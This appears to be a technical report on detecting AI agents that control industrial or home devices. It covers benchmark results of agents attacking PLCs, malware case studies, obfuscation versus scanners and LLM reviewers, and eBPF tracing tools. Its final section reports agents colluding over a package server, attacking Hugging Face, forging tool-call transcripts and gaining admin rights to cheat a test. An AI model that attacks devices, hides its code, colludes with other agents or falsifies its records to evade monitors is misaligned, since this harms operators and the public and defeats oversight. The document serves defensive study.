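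| Controller and protocol | Found the service | Read valid data | Wrote a value | Held the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-300, S7comm | 60 | 60 | 60 | 26 |
| Schneider M241, Modbus | 59 | 58 | 58 | 32 |
| Beckhoff CX2030, ADS | 60 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Mitsubishi R08CPU, MC/SLMP | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| All controllers | 191 | 142 | 141 | 75 |

The agents failed on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers for different reasons. They found the Beckhoff service every time but usually could not set up a connection that returned data. Of the 48 attempts that stopped at this stage, 40 used all 100 actions. The researchers' own test program had read and written data from the same kind of sandbox, so a working connection was possible. The agents were not allowed to add routes on the controller, so they had to find client settings that worked with its existing routes.

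On the Mitsubishi controller, every agent that found the service also read data from it. Finding it was harder and took a median of 37.5 actions in the successful attempts. The service used UDP, which sends messages without first opening a connection. A UDP service may not answer a general network scan, so an agent may have to guess the protocol before it gets any reply. The failed attempts therefore don't show that Mitsubishi's messages are hard to build.

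Only two models got past either obstacle. GPT 5.5 read data in 9 of its 12 attempts on the Beckhoff controller and 7 of 12 on the Mitsubishi. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 3 attempts on the Beckhoff and 5 on the Mitsubishi. The other three models never read data from either controller in 72 attempts. GPT 5.5 also accounted for 38 of the 75 attempts that reached the harmful goal.

Zhou and colleagues call these difficulties "eroding friction rather than durable security boundaries". They argue that an agent can recover the missing knowledge by trying things and reading the responses. At least one attempt succeeded on every combination of controller and process. When the researchers replaced the four controllers with a simulated one that used Modbus, all 60 attempts changed a value linked to the process, compared with 137 of 240 on the real controllers. An operator who relies on an obscure protocol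 for protection is therefore assuming that the attacker will use a weaker model.

The word "eroding" somewhat overstates the results. The researchers compared models from roughly the same period, so they did not measure whether the obstacle shrank over time. They also ran each protocol on only one controller, so they could not separate the protocol's difficulty from the effects of the controller's settings or the quality of the client library. Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators restrict access to the controllers and limit which values a session may change, and this advice does not depend on settling those questions.

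Sending valid protocol messages was also only part of the task. In 62 of the 137 attempts that changed a process-linked value, the agent still failed to hold the process in the harmful state, because the controller corrected it or a safety limit intervened. In a separate comparison on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, giving agents more detailed process readings raised the success rate after such a write from 44.2% to 64.0%. An agent that only has to switch a pump on or change a set point has an easier task.

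### What the benchmark leaves open about self-written code

PLCBench measures protocol use and does not test concealment. The prompt described the work as authorised, a program outside the agent's control recorded every action, and no investigator searched the sandbox afterwards. The researchers had put pymodbus in every sandbox, so finding it there would not have shown whether an agent had used Modbus or attacked the Siemens controller.

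The high success rates on S7comm and Modbus also don't show that the agents could have succeeded without libraries. Zhou and colleagues do not count, even in their appendices, how often agents bypassed the supplied libraries and built messages themselves. They plan to withhold the exact commands from successful attacks on the real controllers, so other researchers may not be able to count these cases either.

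The prompt gave agents an innocent reason to write some of the code by hand. It included a warning that one module was missing from the current version of python-snap7, the Siemens library, and a recommendation to pack bytes with struct instead. An agent that followed this advice could use python-snap7 for the connection and its own code to convert the values, and its byte-packing would not be a sign of concealment.

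Investigators can also use the benchmark's scoring rules. The researchers counted a read as successful only if a network capture from outside the sandbox showed a reply from the controller that contained data. Importing a library, opening a socket or configuring a route was not enough, nor was the agent's own claim of success. Similarly, self-written Modbus code found on a disk does not by itself show that a read succeeded.

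### Language models and protocol specifications

A more direct test would give a model only a protocol's specification and check whether its code worked with a real device. Few such tests seem to have been published, and the closest research measures related skills.

*RFCLLM* (2026) tests how well language models reason about protocol state machines, which describe the stages of a connection and the messages that move it from one stage to the next. Its 1,482 questions cover 16 internet protocols with 118 states and 334 transitions. Reasoning about stages matters for OPC UA, where a client that sends the right message at the wrong stage gets an error, but much less for Modbus, which has hardly any stages. The test doesn't involve writing working code, so a good score would not show that a model could build an OPC UA client.

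*Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (2025) describes a tool, PARVAL, that works in the opposite direction, from code back to message format. PARVAL uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to turn a program's source code into a formal description of the messages the program handles, then compares that description with the official specification to find differences. The researchers applied it to one C program, which handles a protocol that routers use to check whether a link is working.

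An investigator could use the same approach on an unfamiliar script. If a model concludes that the script builds a message with a 7-byte header, a one-byte code and two two-byte numbers, comparing that format with public specifications should identify the protocol as Modbus, even if the script never names it. PARVAL's test on a single, openly written program doesn't show how accurate this approach would be on short scripts written by an agent, or how many innocent scripts it would mistake for device control.

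The better evidence that models can write simple protocol code is indirect. A Modbus write has fewer parts than many file formats that coding agents handle routinely, and its specification has been public for decades. An investigator should assume that a current agent can code one without a library. The same assumption is plausible for OPC UA with certificates but has less support.

### What analysts recognised in TRITON

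People have written industrial malware with and without ready-made libraries, and analysts could identify the protocol in both cases. TRITON, also known as TRISIS or HatMan, targets Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut a plant down safely when conditions become dangerous. SecurityWeek reports that it came to light in August 2017, after an attack on a critical infrastructure organisation in the Middle East.

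The controllers use TriStation, a protocol that the security blog samvartaka (2018) describes as proprietary, undocumented and without authentication. The attackers therefore had no public specification to follow. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests that they could have worked out the protocol from a similar documented one and from traffic between an engineer's computer and a controller. In Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack*, Reid Wightman of Dragos says that they appear to have reverse-engineered the vendor's software. His team doubted that they had obtained the code from a vendor because the attackers' version of the protocol had oddities.

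The attackers wrote the protocol code in Python and divided it into four modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| TsLow | Builds, sends and reads individual messages |
| TsBase | Performs single actions, such as loading a program or reading the controller's status |
| TsHi | Combines those actions into longer tasks |
| TS_cnames | Translates message codes, error codes and key positions into readable names |

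None of these modules came from a public package, so an inventory of installed packages would not have listed a TriStation library. The files still contained clues. TS_cnames was in effect a dictionary of the protocol, and the code used UDP port 1502. CISA also found a module with checksum settings for Modbus, which TriStation doesn't use. The agency could not explain why it was there, but suggested that it came from another project involving industrial equipment.

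The attackers tried to hide their work by naming the main program trilog.exe, after a legitimate tool for reading Triconex logs, and supplying the modules in compiled form. But Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* reports that they used the default settings of the packaging program Py2Exe, so analysts could easily recover the files. Investigators discovered the attack after an error put the safety controller into a failed state and production stopped, not through a scan of those files.

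TriStation had no public specification, which made the malware's protocol code harder to write and also harder for analysts to read. Decoding TriStation took them far more work than decoding Modbus would have. *TRITON* (Carcano, 2018) describes how researchers at Nozomi Networks bought Triconex parts, assembled a working system and took apart the vendor's software. Using that and the malware, they interpreted the protocol and built an extension for Wireshark, a program for viewing network traffic, that displays TriStation messages and detects TRITON's activity.

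CISA published a set of file patterns that match the known TRITON files. The patterns for trilog.exe come from small controller programs embedded in it and from two marker numbers, not from the code that builds TriStation messages, so they would not match a different program that used the same protocol. An agent's script that only changes a set point would have no embedded controller program to match. CISA also warns that matching these patterns is not a reliable way to detect the malware, because the files may not be on the workstation.

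Later Triconex controllers require signed programs, which should make self-written code harder to use. CISA doubts that this would stop an attacker for long, because the signing certificates are on the engineer's workstation and a modified script could use them. Such a script would at least give investigators a new clue, because it would have to include code that finds the certificate and uses its key.

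### Malware built on a public library

LIGHTWORK, part of the COSMICENERGY malware, sends commands to electricity equipment over the IEC 60870-5-104 protocol. Dragos (2023) found that most of its code came from lib60870-C, a public library for that protocol, while the power-grid malware families CRASHOVERRIDE and Industroyer2 contained a custom library for it. This difference helped Dragos conclude that LIGHTWORK was not a variant of either.

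LIGHTWORK was also unusually easy to read. Its developers had left the original names in the compiled program, so Dragos recovered the name of every function and argument. The developers had also fixed one network setting at 1 for all messages, so the program would work only on equipment configured to match. An investigator could have used that setting to narrow down the target even if the developers had written the protocol code themselves.

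Searching for known protocol libraries is still worthwhile because malware developers may continue to use public ones to save work. Industrial Cyber's *CosmicEnergy OT malware linked to Russian emergency response exercises* reports that Mandiant, the security company, lists the use of open-source protocol libraries among the trends that could appear in future industrial malware. FrostyGoop fits this trend, as it uses a Modbus library that Unit 42 calls "relatively obscure".

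Comparing TRITON with LIGHTWORK is a poor way to judge how much a library helps analysts, because the two programs differ in much more than whether they use one. TRITON was a large program for an undocumented protocol, while LIGHTWORK was a small one for a public standard. Both also contained readable names that their developers could have removed without changing any of the messages sent to the equipment.

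## When the code is obfuscated

Obfuscation makes code harder to understand without changing what it does. An agent could obfuscate a script that sends Modbus commands, whether the script uses pymodbus or builds the messages itself. The controller would receive the same bytes and respond the same way, but static inspection (examining files without running them) would reveal less about the script.

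### What an investigator can no longer read

The greenhouse thermostat script writes 210 to register 10 if the temperature is below 18 degrees. An investigator who reads the script relies on its names, its visible text and numbers, and the order of its steps. Obfuscation can hide all of these:

| What obfuscation hides | What the investigator loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Names of variables and functions | Clues such as "heater_target" | The numbers 10 and 210, and the call that sends them |
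| Text and numbers | Searches for the controller's address, port 502 or register 10 | Code that restores the hidden values before the script uses them |
| Program structure | The link between the temperature reading and the write | Individual calls, such as the one that opens a connection |

Renaming usually hides the least. Even if the agent has renamed everything else, a script that loads pymodbus will normally call the library's functions by their published names. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested three Java obfuscation programs in *More Context, Mixed Results*, and all three left names from outside libraries readable. Some other obfuscation methods also disguise library calls.

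Hiding the text and numbers in the code defeats the simplest searches, including a search for an address, a register and a write command in the same file. Disguising the code's structure makes it harder to trace a value back to its origin. The investigator might find the call that sends a number but not be able to tell which number it sends, or whether the temperature affects that number.

### Rice's theorem

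Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it ever sends a write command. The same is true of any other question about what a program does, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

No checker can always determine whether a program will write to register 10. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P that never contacts a device will finish. We would make a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, writes to register 10, and we would run the checker on that new program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it finishes.

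The theorem applies to readable programs as well as obfuscated ones, but it doesn't mean that most programs are impossible to check. For example, anyone who reads the greenhouse logging script can see that it never writes to the heater. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a file's text, such as whether it contains the word "write_register".

A checker can also avoid the problem by approving only programs that it can prove are harmless and rejecting all others. If its proofs are sound, it will never approve a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. How useful it is in practice depends on how many harmless programs it rejects.

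Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) show in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* that working out the exact values in some obfuscated programs is at least as hard as 3-satisfiability, a logic problem with no known method that is fast in every case. This result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular obfuscated script may still be easy to analyse.

### Virus scanners and three worms

Moser and colleagues also tested obfuscation on three real worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers. They used four commercial virus scanners and a more advanced detector, which looks for programs that find their own file and copy it elsewhere. All five detected the original worms.

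After obfuscation, the Kaspersky and Ikarus scanners and the advanced detector missed all three worms, while the McAfee and AntiVir scanners each missed one. McAfee and AntiVir did better because they also looked for fixed bytes in the worms' stored data, which the obfuscation had not changed. When the researchers altered those bytes, these scanners failed too.

The researchers applied the obfuscation to 774 Linux applications and recorded crashes in only 11. The simpler form of obfuscation increased code size by 237% on average and made demanding programs take about 50% longer to run. That slowdown would hardly matter to a script that sends one command a minute.

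Three worms are a small sample, and detectors have changed a lot since 2007. But the test does show that looking for behaviour instead of exact text isn't enough if the detector can't work out the behaviour from the file. Moser and colleagues recommended also observing programs as they run.

### Language models as code reviewers

An investigator might ask a language model what an obfuscated script does. *Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) tested three models on code obfuscated by a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The test used 40 C functions, 20 with a security flaw and 20 without, and included no malware, although the paper's title refers to malware detection. The researchers asked each model about each function three times and used the majority answer.

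| Model | Flawed functions found, before → after | Safe functions wrongly flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 → 16 of 20 | 5 → 15 of 20 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 15 → 16 of 20 | 8 → 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 → 18 of 20 | 8 → 14 of 20 |

The models became less accurate because they flagged more of the safe functions. Across all three models, false alarms doubled from 21 to 42, while correctly identified flaws rose from 46 to 50. Böke and Torka write that obfuscation made the models miss more flaws, but their results contradict this for two of the three. The test was easier than a real investigation because the researchers showed the models the original source code first.

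Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, ran a much larger test of 15 models on 565 files in four programming languages. Every file had a known flaw. GPT-4o rewrote the files using 19 obfuscation techniques, which the researchers combined into 12 versions of each file. A model succeeded only if it identified the right type of flaw.

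Obfuscation hardly changed the overall number of successes. In the Python files, 7.5% of results went from success to failure, while 6.7% went from failure to success. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes misleading names and comments, so the model focuses more on what the code does.

This result is less reassuring because the models had identified only 11% to 27% of the flaws in the original Python files. If GPT-4o accidentally removed a flaw while rewriting a file, the models' failure to find it would also have counted as an effect of obfuscation.

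Some methods lowered success rates much more than the averages suggest. The worst was virtualization, in which a program runs through its own built-in interpreter. It cut DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 17% to 1% on the C files, but only from 24% to 19% on the Python files. On a small selection of files, two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, usually did better than the models alone, but virtualization still caused failures on the C and C++ files.

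When Li and colleagues counted any report of a flaw as a success, even one of the wrong type, obfuscation often seemed to help models find flaws. One Qwen model's score on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after renaming. The main test had no safe files, so this rise may only mean that the model became more likely to report a flaw in any file, safe or not. The false alarms in Böke and Torka's study make that explanation plausible.

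Neither study tested code that controls a device. Recognising a Modbus write may be easier than finding a flaw, because the investigator knows what to look for, whereas the Python files in Li and colleagues' test contained 89 types of flaw. But a script that changes a heater's set point may have no flaws, so a model that is good at finding flaws could still miss it.

### Recovering the original meaning

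Language models can sometimes undo part of the obfuscation. Queyrut and colleagues tested three models on 51 recent Java projects. The models had to find the names that an obfuscation program had replaced, then suggest meaningful new ones. The best setup, which let the model look up other parts of the project, achieved an F1 score of 91.56% for finding replaced names. The models rarely recovered the exact original names, and the best overall result was 16.42%.

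An investigator often doesn't need the exact name. In one example, a model suggested "getResource" for a function originally called "getURL", and "logger" for "log". If a model named a thermostat's hidden function "set_temperature" instead of "write_heater_target", the investigator would still know where to look. Giving the models more code didn't always help, and they had more trouble with longer functions. Disguising the program's structure lowered their scores more than encrypting its text did.

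A model may also understand obfuscated code without restoring it first. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) tested seven models on tasks such as translating a program into another language. The stronger models, including GPT-4.1, passed the tests on the first attempt about 90% of the time when they translated obfuscated code. Asking the same model to restore the code beforehand fixed some failed translations but broke many that had worked.

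Compiled programs are a harder case. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested models on code that analysts had reconstructed from compiled files. After one type of obfuscation, Qwen2.5-Coder raised the score for matching the original code's wording from 33.24% to 49.38%, but raised the score for preserving the code's meaning only from 71.04% to 73.34%.

Investigators should treat a restored script as a lead. If it shows a possible write to register 10, they should check that step in the original file, because the model may have changed a number or invented a plausible purpose.

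### Scanners for malicious Python packages

Scanners that check packages on PyPI face a similar problem, because attackers sometimes obfuscate malicious packages before uploading them. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, measured how much obfuscation reduces detection:

| Study | Scanner | Recall on original packages | Recall on obfuscated packages |
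|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues | GuardDog | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | Their detector | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | Their detector, retrained on obfuscated packages | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | GuardDog | 94.4% | 81.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | PyGuard, their detector | 99.1% | 99.0% |

GuardDog, a scanner with fixed rules, performed very differently in the two studies, partly because Montaruli and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless packages. They also made the test harder by repeatedly adjusting the obfuscation until their detector was less likely to recognise a package. Guo and colleagues used one obfuscation program and did not adjust its output to defeat a particular scanner.

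The two tests also differed in whether they obfuscated harmless packages. Montaruli and colleagues obfuscated only the malicious ones, so their retrained detector may have learned partly to treat obfuscation as a sign of malice. Guo and colleagues obfuscated both groups, so the scanners had to tell them apart in other ways. PyGuard, which uses a language model to describe what the code does, still found nearly all the malicious packages, but its false alarms rose from 2 among about 2,400 harmless packages to 25 among about 1,000 obfuscated ones.

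Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a large collection. Montaruli and colleagues ran their final detector on 37 days of PyPI uploads, which contained 216 known malicious packages. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it found 180 of them but also flagged 781 harmless packages. At 0.1%, it found 92 and flagged 81 harmless ones. PyPI had ended its own scanning trial after two years because it produced too many false alarms.

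A more sensitive setting is practical when there are fewer packages to check. When the researchers checked 1,596 package releases used by a software company, a setting meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 46 false alarms in 37 days, a little more than one a day. An agent's workspace may hold few enough new files for an operator to accept a similar setting. But the detector looks for theft and remote control, so it might miss a script that only sends a number to a heater.

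Harmless code often triggers these scanners because it uses the same functions as malware. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan that flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and 113 of those were malicious. The 31 false alarms were 25 test demonstrations and 6 pranks, such as a package that displayed "Crazy Thursday" messages.

### Obfuscation as a warning sign

An obfuscated file can be suspicious even if nobody can work out what it does. Moser and colleagues suggested flagging programs with obvious signs of obfuscation, but warned that developers also use it to protect their intellectual property.

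Many malicious packages are not obfuscated. In Montaruli and colleagues' first collection of PyPI uploads, 66 of the 254 malicious packages they detected (26%) used some form of obfuscation. In the second, 40 of 92 (43%) did. The true shares may be higher, because the detectors could have missed better-disguised packages. The researchers don't report how many harmless packages were obfuscated, so their figures don't show how strongly obfuscation points to malice.

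Many ordinary files are also hard to read:

| File | Ordinary reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Minified JavaScript, with short names and no spacing | Web pages load faster | Compare it with the published release |
| Compiled Python file | Python saves one when it imports a module | Look for the matching source file |
| Compiled library inside a package | It runs faster than Python code | Compare its checksum with the package's published files |
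| Program packed into a single file | It runs without a separate Python installation | Ask for the source and build it again |
| Long block of encoded text | It may hold an image or other data | Decode it without running it |

A scanner that flags everything unreadable would raise alarms on most computers with a web project or a numerical library. Setting aside files that match a published release or the original container image can reduce these alarms. However, a match shows only that the file is unchanged, and the published version could itself be malicious.

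The remaining files deserve more attention, especially those the agent wrote. An agent tidying a spreadsheet has no obvious reason to disguise a script, whereas a software company may obfuscate a product to protect it from competitors. A minified file is normal if the operator asked the agent to build a website. Nobody appears to have measured how often coding agents produce unreadable files during ordinary work, so the false-alarm rate of this test is unknown.

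### Running only code that a reviewer can read

An operator can turn this warning into a rule by refusing to run any agent-written code that a reviewer can't read and explain. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reviewer is allowed to reject a harmless script that is too hard to understand. The agent can then write a clearer version.

The rule has to cover one-line commands as well as saved scripts. The computer has to run exactly the version the reviewer approved, which it can confirm by comparing checksums. If a program needs compiling, the operator should compile it from the approved source instead of accepting a compiled file from the agent.

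Montaruli and colleagues use an estimate of one minute to check a scanner's alert. At that speed, a reviewer would need about 80 minutes for the 79 file changes in an average session from Khan and K S's sample, and understanding a long script would take longer. A language model could do the first check more cheaply, but if it behaved like the models in Böke and Torka's test, it would reject many harmless scripts that were hard to read.

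Nobody can apply the rule to everything on the computer. Home Assistant alone needs hundreds of Python modules, and many common packages contain compiled code. A practical version would allow outside packages whose releases are on an approved list and require readable code only from the agent. This leaves a gap if an approved package can already control devices, as pymodbus can.

Readable code can also mislead a reviewer about its purpose. A function called "log_temperature" can write to a register, and a comment can describe the wrong device by mistake or on purpose. Li and colleagues note that misleading comments have confused language models in earlier research. The reviewer has to trace what the code does rather than trust its names or comments.

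Two scripts can also use the same functions for harmless and malicious purposes. Guo and colleagues compare a harmless package, gen_wrappers, with a malicious one, gmgeoip, both of which encode data and contact a web address. The harmless package fetches an image from a server on the same computer, while the malicious one sends a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside site. Three scanners wrongly flagged the harmless package. A person could tell the two apart by looking at what data each package handles and where that data goes.

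A reviewer who knows what data a script sends and where it goes may still not know what the script does to a device. To know what a write to register 10 does, the reviewer also needs the register map. If the script opens a valve through a tool server, someone could change the server's settings after the review so that the approved script opens a different valve.

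## Records of what the program did, and whether the agent can alter them

Obfuscation changes a program's code, but not the requests the program has to make to the operating system. These requests, called system calls, go to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to the hardware. A program can do arithmetic by itself, but it needs system calls to start another program, open a file or serial port, or make a network connection. A record of these calls can reveal that a script is controlling a device, even if nobody can read the script.

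### The system calls behind a command

Suppose an agent obfuscates the greenhouse thermostat script and saves it as tidy.py. On Linux, the script would still make calls like these when it runs:

| System call | What it does | What a record can show |
|---|---|---|
| execve | Starts a program | The Python interpreter, the file name tidy.py and the process that started it |
| openat | Opens a file | A settings file, a private key or a serial port, which Linux treats as a file |
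| connect | Opens a network connection | The controller's address and port 502 |
| sendto | Sends data | The Modbus message, if the recording program copies its content |

When the greenhouse is too cold, the script sends the message 00 01 00 00 00 06 01 06 00 0A 00 D2. The eighth byte, 06, is the function code for a write, and the last four bytes give register 10 and the value 210. The script may have hidden these numbers until it needed them, but it has to send them in this form because the controller accepts no other.

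A record that omits the message's content would not distinguish this script from the harmless logging script, because both connect to port 502 once a minute.

Runtime records also cover only what the program did during the recording. If the greenhouse stayed above 18 degrees all week, the thermostat script would never write to register 10, and its records for that week would look like those of a logging script, although someone who could read the code would find the write.

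### How kernel tracing works

On Linux, an administrator can record system calls with eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel. Its original purpose was to filter network packets. Tracing takes five steps:

1. The administrator writes a small program and chooses where to attach it. A kprobe attaches it to a function in the kernel, such as the one that opens connections. A uprobe attaches it to a function in an ordinary program or library.
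2. The kernel checks the program before loading it, and rejects it if it might never finish or might misuse memory.
3. The kernel runs the program whenever a process reaches the chosen function.
4. The program copies details such as the process number, file name or network address into a buffer. It can skip processes that don't matter to the investigation.
5. An ordinary program outside the kernel reads the buffer and saves the events.

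Nobody has to change the script under observation, so the method doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

If a program encrypts its messages with TLS, the data it passes to the kernel is already unreadable. Many programs encrypt by calling SSL_write, a function in the OpenSSL library. A uprobe on that function can copy the message before OpenSSL encrypts it, and another on SSL_read can copy the reply after decryption. If an agent switched on a lamp over encrypted MQTT, the record could contain the topic "kitchen/lamp/set" and the message "ON", while a network monitor would capture only TLS traffic. The record could also contain the broker password, so whoever stores it has to protect it.

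Two research tools, AgentSight and AgentLoupe, use this method to read an agent's conversation with its language model. Neither tool's paper tests the method on MQTT or any other device protocol. AgentLoupe saves only text it classifies as prompts, responses or tool calls, so it would need to be extended to record commands to a lamp.

### Linking actions to the model's messages

A list of system calls shows what a program did but not why. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to supply the reason by recording the model's messages alongside the system calls and matching the two. Their tool, AgentSight, uses three signals:

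- **Process lineage.** AgentSight tracks which process started which, and ignores processes that don't descend from the agent.
- **Timing.** It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response.
- **Matching text.** It checks whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in a system call.

If the model's response contains "python3 tidy.py" and the agent's software starts that command 200 milliseconds later, all three signals match. Another language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

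In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated goal. An agent that opened a connection to a heater while tidying a spreadsheet would show the same kind of mismatch.

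The paper's two other case studies involved an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six coding agents that delayed one another. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight flags harmless work, so the attack case shows only that detection is possible. The tool slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%, based on three runs of each.

### Tracing a scheduled job to a conversation

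AgentSight's signals work best when the agent acts immediately. Suppose an agent adds the thermostat script to cron's table of scheduled jobs on Monday and then exits. When cron starts the script on Tuesday, the new process descends from cron, not from the agent, and starts a day after the model's response.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this problem with labels. When their tool detects a prompt on its way to a language model, it gives that exchange a number and labels the thread, or line of execution, that sent the prompt. The label then spreads in these ways:

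| Event | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| A labelled process starts another process | The new process receives the label |
| A labelled process writes to a file | The file receives the label |
| A process opens or runs a labelled file | The process receives the label |
| A labelled process uses a network connection | The connection receives the label |
| A process receives data over a labelled connection | The receiving process gets the label |

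In the greenhouse example, the script and the cron table would both carry Monday's label. On Tuesday, cron would get the label from the table and the new process would get it from the script, so the connection to port 502 would carry it too. An investigator could then use the label to find and read the conversation that led to the connection. If the operator had asked the agent to keep the greenhouse above 18 degrees, the conversation would clear the agent of secretly controlling the device.

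Labels could spread too far if every process kept every label it encountered, so AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and records the link to the old one. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones.

Bao and colleagues measured how long Claude Code took to finish three tasks. The times are averages of five runs:

| Task | No tracing | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | AgentLoupe's overhead |
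|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s | 174.65 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 102.90 s | 108.40 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23.00 s | 23.40 s | 24.78 s | 7.7% |

Small differences in these results mean little. With label-spreading switched off, compilation seemed to run 0.1% faster under AgentLoupe than with no tracing, which must be chance.

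The researchers also tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, a user asked the agent to set up an hourly cron job that opened a remote-control connection. The connection went to the same computer, not to an outside attacker. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and traced the connection to the conversation in which the agent wrote the script. A language model that reviewed the record rated the threat at level 5 with a confidence of 0.95.

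The other attack used AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read at the start of a session. In one session, the agent added an instruction to run a command, and in a later session it followed that instruction after an ordinary request. AgentLoupe used 126 log entries to link the two sessions through the file, and the reviewing model gave a confidence of 0.90. A line in OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md could have a similar effect.

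Two successful cases don't show how often the labels are wrong, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the false-positive and false-negative rates "remain unquantified". A false positive could occur if an agent wrote one line to a file that many programs read. All those programs might receive the agent's label, and an engineer's legitimate command could appear to come from the agent. A false negative could occur if data passed between programs by a route that AgentLoupe doesn't monitor.

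Bao and colleagues predict from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they leave a comparison of the tools under the same conditions to future work. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, which a restart would normally clear. The paper doesn't report whether a job scheduled before a restart is still linked to the conversation afterwards.

### What the records miss

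A connection to a relay may reveal little about why the agent made it. If an agent contacts Home Assistant, a record of system calls shows the hub's address and port, which would be the same whether the agent was reading the weather or switching off a freezer. A uprobe could show the message if the agent's program used a library that the tracer covers. Even then, only someone who knows the hub's settings could tell what a message such as "run scene 4" does.

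The labels also cover only the computer AgentLoupe runs on. If an agent sends an instruction to a tool server on another machine, AgentLoupe can label the connection but not the server's process, because a different kernel runs it. The operator would also need a tracer on that machine, or the server's own log.

AgentLoupe reads encrypted text only from OpenSSL and BoringSSL, a related library. Programs in Go normally use Go's own encryption code, and some device-control software, such as FrostyGoop, is written in Go. For these programs, the tracer would still record the connection but not the message. The link to the conversation can also be missing, because AgentLoupe labels an exchange only after it has found a prompt in decrypted traffic. An agent that uses a model on the same computer without TLS might therefore never receive a label.

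Text that the tracer reads before encryption can also be unreadable because the agent encoded it first. Investigators faced this problem on a large scale in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could read most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted payloads.

### Whether an agent can alter the records

Zheng and colleagues describe the points where AgentSight collects data as "tamper-proof", but they don't report trying to tamper with them. Loading and removing eBPF programs normally requires administrator rights, so an agent with an ordinary account can't switch off the tracer. An agent that gains administrator rights can stop it, change its settings or delete its saved events.

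The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the best available evidence of what agents do to records when they have a reason to change them. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the incident involved no pumps, lamps or other physical devices. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were in separate sandboxes without general internet access, but they could install software from a shared package server.

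METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents used the package server as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

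According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the incident doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way.

At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. In every case METR saw, they aimed to fool the scorer, not a human investigator.

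How far they got depended on the record:

| Record | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Logs inside an agent's own container | Agents could edit or delete them, but these were not the main record |
| Transcripts that OpenAI kept | About 7% contained some false tool calls; METR detected no later edits but could not rule them out |
| Messages on the package server | Agents tried to change or delete some, and METR saw no attempt succeed |

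In the false tool calls, the transcript listed one command while the computer ran another. One transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, and the preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts. The 7% is probably an underestimate, because METR's automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

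A false record of a tool call is a more serious problem for an investigator than a deleted log. An agent that controls devices could leave a transcript that lists "read temperature" when the computer had actually opened a valve. Comparing the transcript with a kernel trace could expose the difference, provided the agent didn't also control the tracer. OpenAI reports that two agents independently gained administrator rights on the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes, so they could have altered a tracer running inside those machines.

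Some records were incomplete even where no tampering had succeeded. Containers sometimes reset and lost recent activity, and most transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent did. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

Agents may have been able to alter the message board's own records. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to the system that held the records, and OpenAI didn't copy them until 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change the messages, partly because they had little reason to.

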